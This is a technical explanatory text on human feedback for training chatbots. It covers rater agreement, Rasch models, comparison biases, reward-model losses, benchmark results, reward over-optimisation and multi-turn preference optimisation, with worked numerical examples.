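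*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), a later overview by two of the same researchers and a colleague, quotes only those two figures and concludes that the supposed advantage of comparisons "turned out to be false" for translation. The raw figures support only the weaker conclusion that neither form was clearly more reliable. *Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), however, cites earlier work which found that raters agreed more, both with each other and with themselves, when they ranked translations than when they scored them.

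The students found comparing pairs slightly easier than giving star ratings. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), they gave comparing an average of 5.69 and star ratings 4.8. Star raters had trouble weighing different types of error and rating long sentences with few but essential errors. People comparing pairs struggled when both translations were similar or similarly bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on standardised star ratings and another on the comparisons, and tested both on 1,314 new translations. They checked how well the predicted scores ranked translations by the number of edits needed to match a professional version. Both rank correlations were low, at 0.22 for the model trained on star ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. (The original figures are negative, because fewer edits mean a better translation.)

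Human reliability can't explain this gap, because the researchers also trained both kinds of model on scores that a program had calculated from professional translations, with no human noise, and still got 0.26 against 0.13. The gap may arise because comparisons don't determine the zero point for each source sentence, while the test ranked translations of many different sentences together.

Finally, they used the reward models to train the general translation system. They measured its quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with professional translations.

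| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| **None beyond the starting system** | 27.0 |
| **Directly on the logged star ratings** | 27.5 |
| **With the reward model from comparisons** | 27.8 |
| **With the reward model from stars** | 28.1 |
| **With the reward model from stars, inconsistent raters removed** | 28.1 |

Ratings of 800 translations raised the system's score by an impressive 1.1 points, though unlimited automatic scores based on professional translations raised it to 32.5. Removing the inconsistent raters nearly doubled agreement on star ratings but did not improve the final system.

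The likely reason is that the reward model learned from the average of all the raters, and averaging already removes much of the noise. If agreement between two raters is α, the reliability of an average over k raters is roughly

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

This gives 0.86 for all 16 star raters, whose alpha is 0.28, and 0.89 for the eight most consistent, whose alpha is 0.51. For pairs, filtering from fourteen raters to five lowers the figure from 0.81 to 0.76, and the reward model trained on the filtered pairs did get slightly worse. These estimates assume that every rater judged every item. If a developer has only one rating per item, an inconsistent rater does much more harm because there are no other ratings to average with.

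The procedure applies to conversations better than the numbers do. A translator can check a sentence against its source, while a chatbot's user may accept many different replies, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence point out. A conversation also takes longer to read, so repeating a quarter of the items would take more time. The 2018 systems made obvious mistakes that current chatbots rarely make, which probably made some judgements easier than they would be today. The benefit of standardising has more support. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), an earlier study with crowdworkers that used a continuous scale instead of stars, combined standardising with quality checks and raised kappa between raters by up to 0.144.

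### Rasch models

Standardising treats a rater's average as a measure of strictness, even if the rater saw unusually bad replies. A many-facet Rasch model avoids this by estimating the quality of the replies and the strictness of the raters together. It comes from educational testing, where examiners also score different candidates. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give this version:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

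The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives score k rather than k − 1. θₙ is the quality of reply n, δᵢ is how hard it is to score well on criterion i (accuracy, for example), and ρⱼ is the severity of rater j. The threshold τⱼₖ describes how reluctant that rater is to move up to score k. A rater who avoids both ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds.

If a reply has a quality of 1 and the criterion and threshold terms are both 0, the log-odds that a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) gives 4 stars over 3 are 1, so the rater chooses 4 in 73% of the cases that end in one of those two scores. For a strict rater (ρ = 2), the log-odds are −1 and the share is 27%. Fitting the model finds the parameter values that make the recorded scores most likely. The shared items make the estimates comparable across raters, because a consistent gap between two raters' scores on the same replies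 can only come from the raters.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 trained raters. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. Rater 10 was severe and also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters, including rater 10, had scored one of those two systems.

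The study is presented as a proof of concept, and its new ranking needs caution. It used a separate Rasch model for each system because a joint model that included the systems could not be estimated. The separate scales may not share a zero point, so some of the changes in rank could come from the method.

Rasch models can also show that a scale doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for signs of hate speech. Its creators had reduced the five answer options about genocide to two, because people hadn't used the five in a sensible order. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate comments with the original answer options. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, with an alpha of 0.76, but their thresholds were out of order, so raters can agree even when the steps of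 a scale don't mean what the developer intended.

They also placed the language models on the scale calibrated by people. All nine were more ready than the median person to label comments hateful. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly less ready to do so, almost halving the odds of a more hateful answer in the largest case. A developer who mixes human and AI ratings therefore needs to calibrate the AI judge too. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which studies raters of summaries, is more cautious and fits separate statistical models for people and AI judges. It then checks how far the predicted ratings differ from the real ones and whether raters used all five scores.

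The standard model assumes that a rater's severity stays constant, but raters may change during an assessment, and earlier items may influence how they score the next one. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) addresses this limitation. More flexible models need more data, so a small project will usually do better with shared items and a simple correction for severity.

### Bias in comparisons

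Pairwise comparisons largely cancel differences in how strict raters are, but raters may still favour the reply they see first or the longer one. Standardising can't remove these biases, because a choice between two replies has no rating scale to adjust. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that individual biases can therefore reduce agreement more on pairwise preferences than on star ratings.

Order bias is the easier one to handle. A developer can add a term βⱼ for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula, where a is the reply shown first:

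P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b) + βⱼ)))

With a first-position bias of β = 0.85, a rater picks the first of two equal replies 70% of the time. If one reply is better by one point, it wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 54% when it comes second. Showing each order equally often brings its average win rate to 70%, close to the unbiased 73%. Random order prevents the bias from favouring either model, but real differences look a little smaller. Repeating some pairs with the replies swapped, without telling the raters, shows which of them have the bias.

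Length bias is harder to correct, because shuffling the replies doesn't change which one is longer. A developer can add a similar term for the difference in length. But longer replies are sometimes better, as they may have been in the study of lawyers, and the correction would then remove a real difference in quality. It is safer to include some test pairs in which one reply is a padded copy of the other. A rater who keeps choosing the padded version needs a reminder of the instructions.

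### When disagreement is information

Calibration assumes that raters are trying to measure the same thing. They are when they check the loan payment, since 327.78 euros is wrong whoever reads it. But two careful people can want different things when they judge whether the budget should be brief or detailed. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that, for preferences in general, one rater's unusual choice isn't enough to show that the label is mistaken.

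Hidden repeats help distinguish error from differences in taste. If a dissenting rater gives a different answer the second time, the dissent was probably noise. If the rater gives the same answer both times and the question has a checkable answer, someone should check it, because either the rater or the majority is making a systematic mistake. If the question is a matter of taste or values, a repeated answer probably reflects real disagreement.

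In the translation study, the five most consistent people who compared pairs had an average alpha of 0.73 with themselves but only 0.39 with each other, so much of their disagreement may have been about what makes a translation good. The eight most consistent star raters averaged 0.55 with themselves and 0.51 with each other. Low agreement can also come from noise. Two people with identical preferences and the same noise as in the three-day test would agree on only 68% of pairs, not much more than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

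Filtering out dissenting raters can distort what the model learns. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer a brief budget and three prefer a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry model puts the gap between the two budgets' scores at ln(7/3), or 0.85 points. If the developer drops two of the three dissenters as outliers, the gap grows to ln(7/1), or 1.95. The reward model then learns that almost everyone wants brevity, and training does little to encourage the policy to ask what each user would like. If the dropped raters share a language or background, the product will also serve that group worse.

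The dissenter may also be the only one who is right. If four raters give five stars to the reply with the wrong loan payment, and the fifth does the calculation and gives it one star, the plain average is 4.2. Reflection's method for Beam, which averages the three raters who agree most, would give 5, and the similar filter for HelpSteer2-Preference carries the same risk. Dropping the items with the most disagreement would remove the reply from the data, even though it is one of the replies the model most needs to learn from.

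A developer can model groups of raters instead of forcing one answer. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* does this for judgements of racism in texts by sorting raters into clusters with similar perspectives and giving each text a separate severity score for each cluster. This method needs many judgements from each rater, but even a small project can store every raw score with an anonymous rater number, so that developers can later check whether the outvoted raters had good reasons to disagree.

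## Training a reward model on ratings, comparisons or both

A reward model learns by predicting raters' judgements. A formula called the loss turns each prediction error into a number, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. Training on the same judgements with different losses can produce different reward models.

For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error. If the model gives reply a the score R(a) and the rater gave it s stars, then

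loss = (R(a) − s)²

Predicting the average rating minimises this loss. In the loan conversation, one rater gave the 327.78-euro reply five stars and the other gave it one, so a model trained on both ratings minimises its loss by predicting 3, which matches neither opinion. But the predicted scores keep the meaning of the raters' scale, so a developer can discard every reply that scores below 2.

For comparisons, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the rater's choice:

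loss = −ln P(a preferred to b) = ln(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Suppose the preferred reply scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives the rater's choice a probability of 69% and a loss of 0.371. If the rater had chosen the other reply, the loss would be 1.171. A wider gap in favor of the preferred reply always lowers the loss, and the formula puts no limit on the scores. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained for HelpSteer2-Preference scored replies from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, and a reply that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

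### Two ways to use the strength of a preference

Raters who choose "much better" give more information than the plain loss can use. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), several projects collected graded preferences and then reduced them to a simple choice before training. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of keeping the grade, which they coded as m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

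scaled loss = m × ln(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

margin loss = ln(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b) − m)))

The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data. The margin loss, which Meta tried for its Llama 2 models in 2023, subtracts the grade from the gap between the two scores, so the preferred reply has to lead by three points to get the same loss that a tie gets under the plain loss. If the preferred reply scores 1.2, the other scores 0.4 and the grade is 3, the plain loss is 0.371, the scaled loss is 1.113 and the margin loss is 2.305.

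A loss's effect on training depends on its slope, which is how quickly the loss falls as the gap widens. The margin loss is twice the scaled loss here, but its effect isn't necessarily twice as large. The table gives each loss for a "much better" pair, with the slope in brackets.

| Gap between the scores | Plain loss | Scaled loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 3.05 (0.95) | 9.15 (2.86) | 6.00 (1.00) |
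| 0.8 (right, but too small) | 0.37 (0.31) | 1.11 (0.93) | 2.31 (0.90) |
| 3 (right, and large) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.14) | 0.69 (0.50) |

When the model scores the preferred response 0.8 points higher, the scaled and margin losses push the scores apart about equally hard. When the model ranks the pair badly wrong, the scaled loss pushes almost three times as hard as the margin loss. When the preferred response already leads by three points, the scaled loss almost stops pushing, while the margin loss still pushes at half strength. The scaled loss therefore trains the model to order the important pairs correctly, while the margin loss trains it to reproduce the size of the difference.

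Wang and colleagues give two arguments for the scaled loss. The stronger one seems to be that raters make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, and the scaled loss gives the close pairs less weight. They also point out that the margin loss stays high for pairs the model already ranks correctly, which they think could push it away from correct predictions. This is only partly convincing, because the margin loss on such a pair always pushes the gap wider in the right direction. It could still do harm by shifting training towards these pairs and away from others.

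Both methods depend on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which the developer chooses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that nothing in the data shows whether "much better" should count twice or three times as much as "slightly better". They make the same objection to a third method, soft labels, which train the model to predict that the preferred reply wins, for example, 95% of the time for the strongest grade and 75% for a slight one. In Bradley-Terry terms, those percentages correspond to gaps of 2.9 and 1.1 points.

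Their alternative is ordinal regression, in which the model learns from the data where one grade ends and the next begins. Suppose it has learned boundaries at gaps of 0, 1 and 2. With a gap of 0.8, it gives "slightly better" a probability of 24%, "better" 22% and "much better" 23%. These add up to 69%, as before, and the other 31% goes to the grades that favour the other reply. Afsharrad and colleagues report that this matched or beat the older losses on several benchmarks, and that its predictions came within one grade of the rater's answer about 85% of the time. This measure is generous because it accepts "slightly better" when the rater's answer was "better".

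### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

Researchers can't easily test whether ratings or comparisons train the better reward model, because most datasets contain only one or the other. HelpSteer2-Preference has both for the same messages and replies, with three to five raters per pair. The ratings cover five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. For the comparisons, raters were told to prioritize following the user's request, then correctness, and to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact.

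Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which even those three were far apart, and the 22% in which the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. Much of that rise is automatic, because the three most similar answers out of five will agree more than all five do. But the filtering did seem to help training. The best combined model lost one point on the test described below when the pairs with widely differing preferences stayed in, and another 0.4 when the average included every rater.

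All the reward models started from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two replies higher. The overall score averages accuracy across four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
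| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with plain loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

An additional step, which used no new data, raised the best combination to 94.1. It moved the model's parameters further in the direction they had changed between the rating stage and the comparison stage.

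The order of the two stages mattered. Training on comparisons first and ratings second scored 92.2, lower than training on ratings alone. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the model's scores go as low as −35 after the first stage and then have to fit a scale from 0 to 4.

They also trained models to write out the raters' reasons before choosing a reply. The best of these scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a version that only picked the better reply. Writing out reasons didn't improve the model's choices here, though it may still help people check a judgement.

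### What the 0.3-point gap can't settle

The best model trained on ratings beat the best one trained on comparisons alone by 0.3 points, or about nine of 2,985 tasks. With accuracy near 93%, random variation in the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues also tested up to four saved versions of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which inflates every score and makes the differences noisier. Changing the loss from plain to scaled raised the score by 1.2 points, four times the gap between ratings and comparisons.

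The rating and comparison models also trained on different amounts of data. The rating models made two passes through HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 messages with two rated replies each. The comparison models made one pass through 6,766 pairs, because a second pass made them worse. The scores that raters had just given may also have influenced their preferences. The results suggest that either kind of label can train a good reward model if the loss uses all the information in the label, but they don't show which kind a developer should pay for.

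The gain from combining them has somewhat better support. Training in two stages gives a model more training as well as more information, so Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with comparisons derived from the helpfulness ratings. That model scored 92.9, no better than the 93.0 from ratings alone, so the extra training doesn't explain the improvement to 93.7, and the raters' own preferences must have added something. But 42 of the messages in the training data shared some wording with RewardBench. Without those messages, the combined model scored 93.3. The same overlap may also have raised the rating model's score.

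Derived comparisons likely did worse because they repeat what the model learned in the first stage and because they have no winner when two replies get the same rating. Raters consistently preferred one reply in nearly half of those tied pairs.

The difference also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained chatbots directly on the pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare replies and corrects for length, the starting model scored 38.1. Training on the raters' preferences raised this to 40.4, and training on derived preferences lowered it to 32.6. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the starting model scored 55.7, the chatbot trained on the raters' preferences scored 52.8, and the one trained on derived preferences scored 47.7.

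Converting ratings into comparisons makes more sense when raters use the scale differently. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a study in which each scientist rated five research hypotheses. The researchers compared only hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so a hypothesis wasn't penalized for having a strict rater. The best reward model correctly predicted about 61% of held-out comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

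Other results are mixed. In the translation study with 800 rated sentences, training on star ratings produced the better reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests whether adding absolute labels to comparisons helps. Its reward model gives each reply a probability for every possible rating, and the chance that one reply beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The researchers trained models of four sizes on comparisons, with and without labels that marked replies as good, normal or bad.

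Across three benchmarks, the extra absolute labels raised the average by 0.3 to 1.0 points. On RewardBench, they lowered the score at every size, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The researchers left RewardBench out of their preferred average because some of its content has leaked into training data. The absolute labels therefore did little to help the model rank replies. They may still be worth collecting if a developer needs to know whether a reply is good enough, which accuracy on pairs doesn't measure.

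### Learning from each reply separately

A reward model can also learn from comparisons without looking at the pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a reply had won or lost its comparison, and used the predicted log-odds of winning as its score. The loss for a pair is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−R(a))) + ln(1 + e^(R(b)))

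where a won and b lost. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, this gives 0.263 + 0.913 = 1.176. The Bradley-Terry loss only needs a to lead, but this one also pushes b below zero, because a score above zero means that a reply would probably win. That gives the scale a fixed point. It also makes each score depend on the competition, since a correct loan answer that always meets a slightly clearer one will have the record of a bad reply.

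Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used an existing reward model in place of human raters and added random errors to its choices. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 replies, and the original reward model scored the picks. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and classification did better when more were. Human preferences for chatbot replies are usually noisier than that, which would favor classification. But the simulated raters' errors depended only on how close two replies were in quality, while people also share biases, such as a preference for long answers.

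The same study tested comparisons between replies to different messages, such as a loan answer and a medical answer. Two replies to one message from the same chatbot are often about equally good, which makes labeling mistakes likely. Replies to different messages tend to differ more in quality. In a worked example, doubling the typical spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. In the simulations, comparisons across messages produced better reward models than comparisons within one message, especially when the replies to each message were similar.

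In principle, comparing answers to different messages would also give their scores a common zero. But the artificial rater used one numerical scale for everything, which people don't have. Someone choosing between a correct loan payment and a good poem may pick the more useful topic, and the reward model would then learn which questions people like. A developer could try comparing answers to similar questions, such as two loan calculations, and first check whether raters make the same choices when asked again.

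### Checking the reward model

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the gap between two replies' scores, so a high score by itself doesn't show that a reply is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, recommends judging such a model by its accuracy on pairs it never saw in training, its calibration and how it performs in use. The model is well calibrated if, when it gives a reply an 80% chance of winning, raters choose that reply about 80% of the time.

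The developer should hold out whole conversations for testing. If a random split puts turn 2 of the loan conversation in the training data and turn 3 in the test set, the model has already been trained on most of the test conversation. Holding out some raters completely is also useful. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 72% of choices in new conversations by raters from the training data, but only 64% by new raters. The model has partly learned the training raters' tastes, and adding new raters would help more than collecting more judgements from the same ones.

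The test set has to be large enough to distinguish between similar reward models. HelpSteer2-Preference kept 352 pairs for validation, which is too few to do this reliably because the margin of error at 75% accuracy is about 4.5 percentage points either way. Noisy raters also limit the accuracy that any model can reach, so a score such as the 61% in the study of scientists is hard to interpret without knowing how often scientists agree with each other.

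Some of the raters used for evaluation should answer a different question from the one used in training. A reward model trained on "which reply is more helpful?" will score well when new raters answer the same question, even if both groups reward confident wrong answers. Asking a few raters only whether the monthly payment is correct would expose this. Mixing feedback formats in the evaluation also helps, because Bansal and colleagues found that training appears more effective when the evaluation uses the same format as the training data.

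### When the predicted reward rises and quality falls

A reward model that passes these checks can still fail during reinforcement learning. Training steers the policy towards replies that score highly, and these will include replies that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. This problem, called over-optimisation, gets worse as the policy is optimised harder against the reward model. Both Anthropic's and Reflection's reward models failed under strong optimisation.

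A small calculation shows how choosing replies by their reward model scores can first improve quality and then reduce it. Suppose the quality of a chatbot's replies varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model gives almost every reply a score equal to its true quality. However, one reply in a thousand cites an invented source. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model gives it 5. The developer generates several replies to each message and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling.

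| Replies to choose from | Average predicted reward | Average true quality | Share with an invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.7 | 63% |

Choosing from 16 replies works almost perfectly. With 1,000 replies to choose from, the predicted reward is the highest in the table, but the chosen replies are worse than ones picked at random. Checking the reward model on ordinary pairs would probably have missed the fault, because it affects only one reply in a thousand. Reinforcement learning carries the same risk, because it keeps making high-scoring replies more common.

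Developers usually slow this down by penalising the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The reward used in training becomes

R(a) − β × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the policy now writes reply a, π₀(a) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a reply that has become a million times more likely loses only 0.69 points. A ratio that large is possible because a reply contains hundreds of words, and small changes in the probability of each one multiply. The penalty limits how far the policy can go, but it doesn't tell the developer when quality starts to fall.

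Only fresh human judgements can show that. At regular points in training, raters could compare the current policy with an earlier version on about 200 new messages, enough to detect a 60% win rate. The developer then compares the raters' choices with the reward model's average predicted win probability on the same pairs. If the reward model predicts an 82% win rate for the new version and raters prefer it in 60% of pairs, the model already overestimates the improvement. If the human win rate falls below 50% while the predicted reward is still rising, the developer should go back to the earlier version and collect new judgements on the replies that the reward model overrated. It also helps to have people read the highest-scoring replies, because invented sources like those in the example would be concentrated there.

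### What benchmark scores predict

Testing a reward model on a benchmark takes fewer resources, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. A benchmark's labels can also favour some models. On the hard chat category, Wang and colleagues' best model scored 85.7 and its closest rival, Skywork-Reward, scored 91.4. The two were within about two points of each other where people had decided which reply was better, but Skywork-Reward led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided, possibly because Skywork-Reward's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

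*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models with 1,865 messages, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most messages, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. One category covers questions with several right answers, such as "name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green.

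A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicted how useful it was for best-of-N sampling. In the test, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 replies to questions in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. Their average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, and the factual accuracy category was the best predictor. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar link for maths and code. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among a few good candidates.

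The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same chatbot with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on similar data reached 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the chatbot to about the level of the DPO version.

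Some high-scoring reward models helped much less. The chatbot improved least when the reward model came from a different line of models, even one built on the same Llama model but trained further in another way. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of messages from those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training method to their own chatbot instead of downloading the reward model.

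The reinforcement learning algorithm can matter more than either. Wang and colleagues used the reward model that scored 94.1 with two algorithms. PPO raised the chatbot's Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6, while REINFORCE, a simpler method that here compared four replies to each message, raised it from 55.7 to 85.0 and made the replies 27% longer. An AI judge gave those scores, and the tests Malik and colleagues used mostly have checkable answers, so neither study shows whether people preferred the result.

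A developer can use a benchmark to rule out weak reward models. A better way to choose among the rest is to train a chatbot briefly with each of two or three of them and have raters compare the chatbots.

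## Learning turn by turn from a score for the whole conversation

When a rater gives the whole loan conversation 5 stars, the developer has to decide how much of that score each of the four replies deserves. The simplest answer to this credit assignment problem is to give them all the same credit. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does this when it has only one score per conversation. The policy holds several conversations from the same opening message, and every reply in a conversation gets the credit

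(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four versions of the loan conversation score 5, 3, 3 and 1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The version that scored 5 is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, so each of its replies gets a credit of 1.41. Training then encourages the wrong payment of 327.78 euros as strongly as the useful clarifying question. If a stricter rater notices the error and this version ends up with the lowest score, training discourages the question as strongly as the error.

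*How Much, Then Where* (2026) notes that language models trained to act over several turns almost always learn from a single final outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes giving every step equal credit as simple and robust but slow to train the early steps that made the difference.

Giving every turn equal credit can work because the mistakes partly average out. If clarifying questions lead to better conversations, they'll appear more often in high-scoring ones. Suppose a question raises the final score by half a star on average, and scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, as the Alexa ratings did. With the error limits used in the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting the effect takes about 140 conversations with the question and 140 without. The two groups must also be comparable. If a policy asks questions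 mainly when a request is confusing, those conversations will score lower for reasons other than the question.

Ratings of single replies avoid shared credit, but they can undervalue a question whose benefit comes only after the user answers.

### The value of a reply

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for what happens after a reply. The return from turn t onward is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the last turn, T:

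Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T

Here rₜ is the reward for turn t, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If raters score only the complete conversation, every reward before the last is zero. With γ = 1, the return at every turn equals the final score, so all turns again get equal credit.

A return describes one conversation, including any luck in how it went. The value of a reply is the average return over all the ways the conversation could continue:

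Q(h, a) = average return after reply a, given the conversation so far h

V(h) = average of Q(h, a) over the replies the policy might write

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

The last quantity, the advantage, measures how much better a reply is than the policy's usual reply at that point. The table applies this to the loan conversation with invented values. It assumes that raters check the payment and that the user's messages don't change the expected score.

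| Point in the conversation | Expected final score | Advantage of the latest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reply | 3.0 | |
| After the clarifying question | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| After the wrong payment | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| After the budget based on it | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| After the polite closing | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The question now gets credit for making a good answer more likely, although the conversation ended badly. The budget and the closing get slightly negative advantages because each was a missed chance to correct the error. The four advantages add up to −2.0, the difference between the final score and the initial expectation, so this method divides the rater's verdict among the replies without changing it. If raters miss the error and reward the confident figure, reply 2 will get a positive advantage. Any recency effect in the final score will also carry over into the values.

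One way to estimate values is to return to the same point and let the policy finish the conversation many times. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, 20 continuations from each of two replies estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.47 stars, so detecting a small advantage takes many more continuations. Another way is to train a value model, also called a critic, to predict the return from the conversation so far.

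Real users can't repeat a conversation 20 times without remembering the earlier attempts, so researchers usually have a language model play the user. Their results then depend on how realistically the model reacts.

### Comparing two complete conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters should compare complete conversations because later turns can change how good an earlier reply was. One of its examples is a chatbot's request for more details before answering, which resembles the clarifying question in the loan conversation.

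Their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), repeats five steps:

1. The policy has two complete conversations from the same starting point.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on stored comparisons, reads both and estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first.
3. A value model estimates that probability from the conversation up to each turn.
4. Training makes a reply more likely if the conversation went better than the value model had predicted, and less likely if it went worse.
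5. The updated policy produces the next pair of conversations.

The last step is self-play, in which the policy always competes against its current self. The value of a reply is the probability that the finished conversation beats another conversation by the same policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The other conversation starts from the beginning, so it can take a completely different route. A budget based on the wrong payment can therefore be compared with conversations that used the right payment, whereas a turn-by-turn comparison would only compare it with another budget based on the wrong payment.

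The theoretical update for each reply is

π_new(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h)^(αη) × π_old(a | h)^(1 − αη) × e^(ηQ(h, a))

where π₀ is the starting model, α sets the strength of the penalty and η is the size of the step. Suppose the policy and the starting model are both equally likely to ask a question or to guess. If conversations with the question win 60% of comparisons, those with the guess win 40%, and η is 1, the question becomes e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely as the guess. Its probability rises from 50% to 55%, leaving aside penalties at later turns.

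Shani and colleagues prove that repeated updates lead to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty is included. The proof covers a simplified setting in which every possible reply has an exact value and its own probability. The version for language models estimates the values with a neural network and leaves out one of the stabilising terms.

### A tutor and a car dealer

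To test the method, Shani and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. Each student prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know which. A good teacher therefore has to find out early and adapt. The researchers trained two small models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one the student. Gemini Ultra then compared pairs of conversations using a short description of good teaching.

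For the main single-turn baseline, the judge compared two teacher replies to the same history and was instructed to consider their effect on the rest of the conversation, as human raters often are. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for ordinary RLHF. They also trained a reward model on comparisons of whole conversations, which separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of self-play. Gemini Ultra judged the results for teachers of two sizes, using 1,000 conversations per comparison.

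| Comparison | Win rate of the first, 770 million parameters | Win rate of the first, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations against RLHF on single replies | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Self-play on whole conversations against RLHF on single replies | 72.3% | 93% to 95% |
| Self-play against RLHF, both on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The range appears because the two published figures for that comparison add up to 102%.) The self-play results in the table come from a variant of MTPO that mixes the policy with the starting model when it generates conversations. The mixing makes the two conversations in a pair more varied and so more informative.

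The first row is the fairest test of whether the unit of feedback matters, because both teachers used RLHF. Whole-conversation feedback had a small advantage for the smaller teacher and a large one for the bigger teacher. Self-play accounts for much of the remaining advantage, so the 72.3% doesn't measure the benefit of judging whole conversations alone.

A second baseline continued the conversation from both replies to the end and compared the results. With RLHF, this did no better than judging the replies directly, although it should have captured the delayed benefit of a good question. In a test with a smaller AI judge, the two methods were almost equal, at 48.5% to 51.5%. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels became outdated as the teacher changed, because they were based on how the old teacher would have continued.

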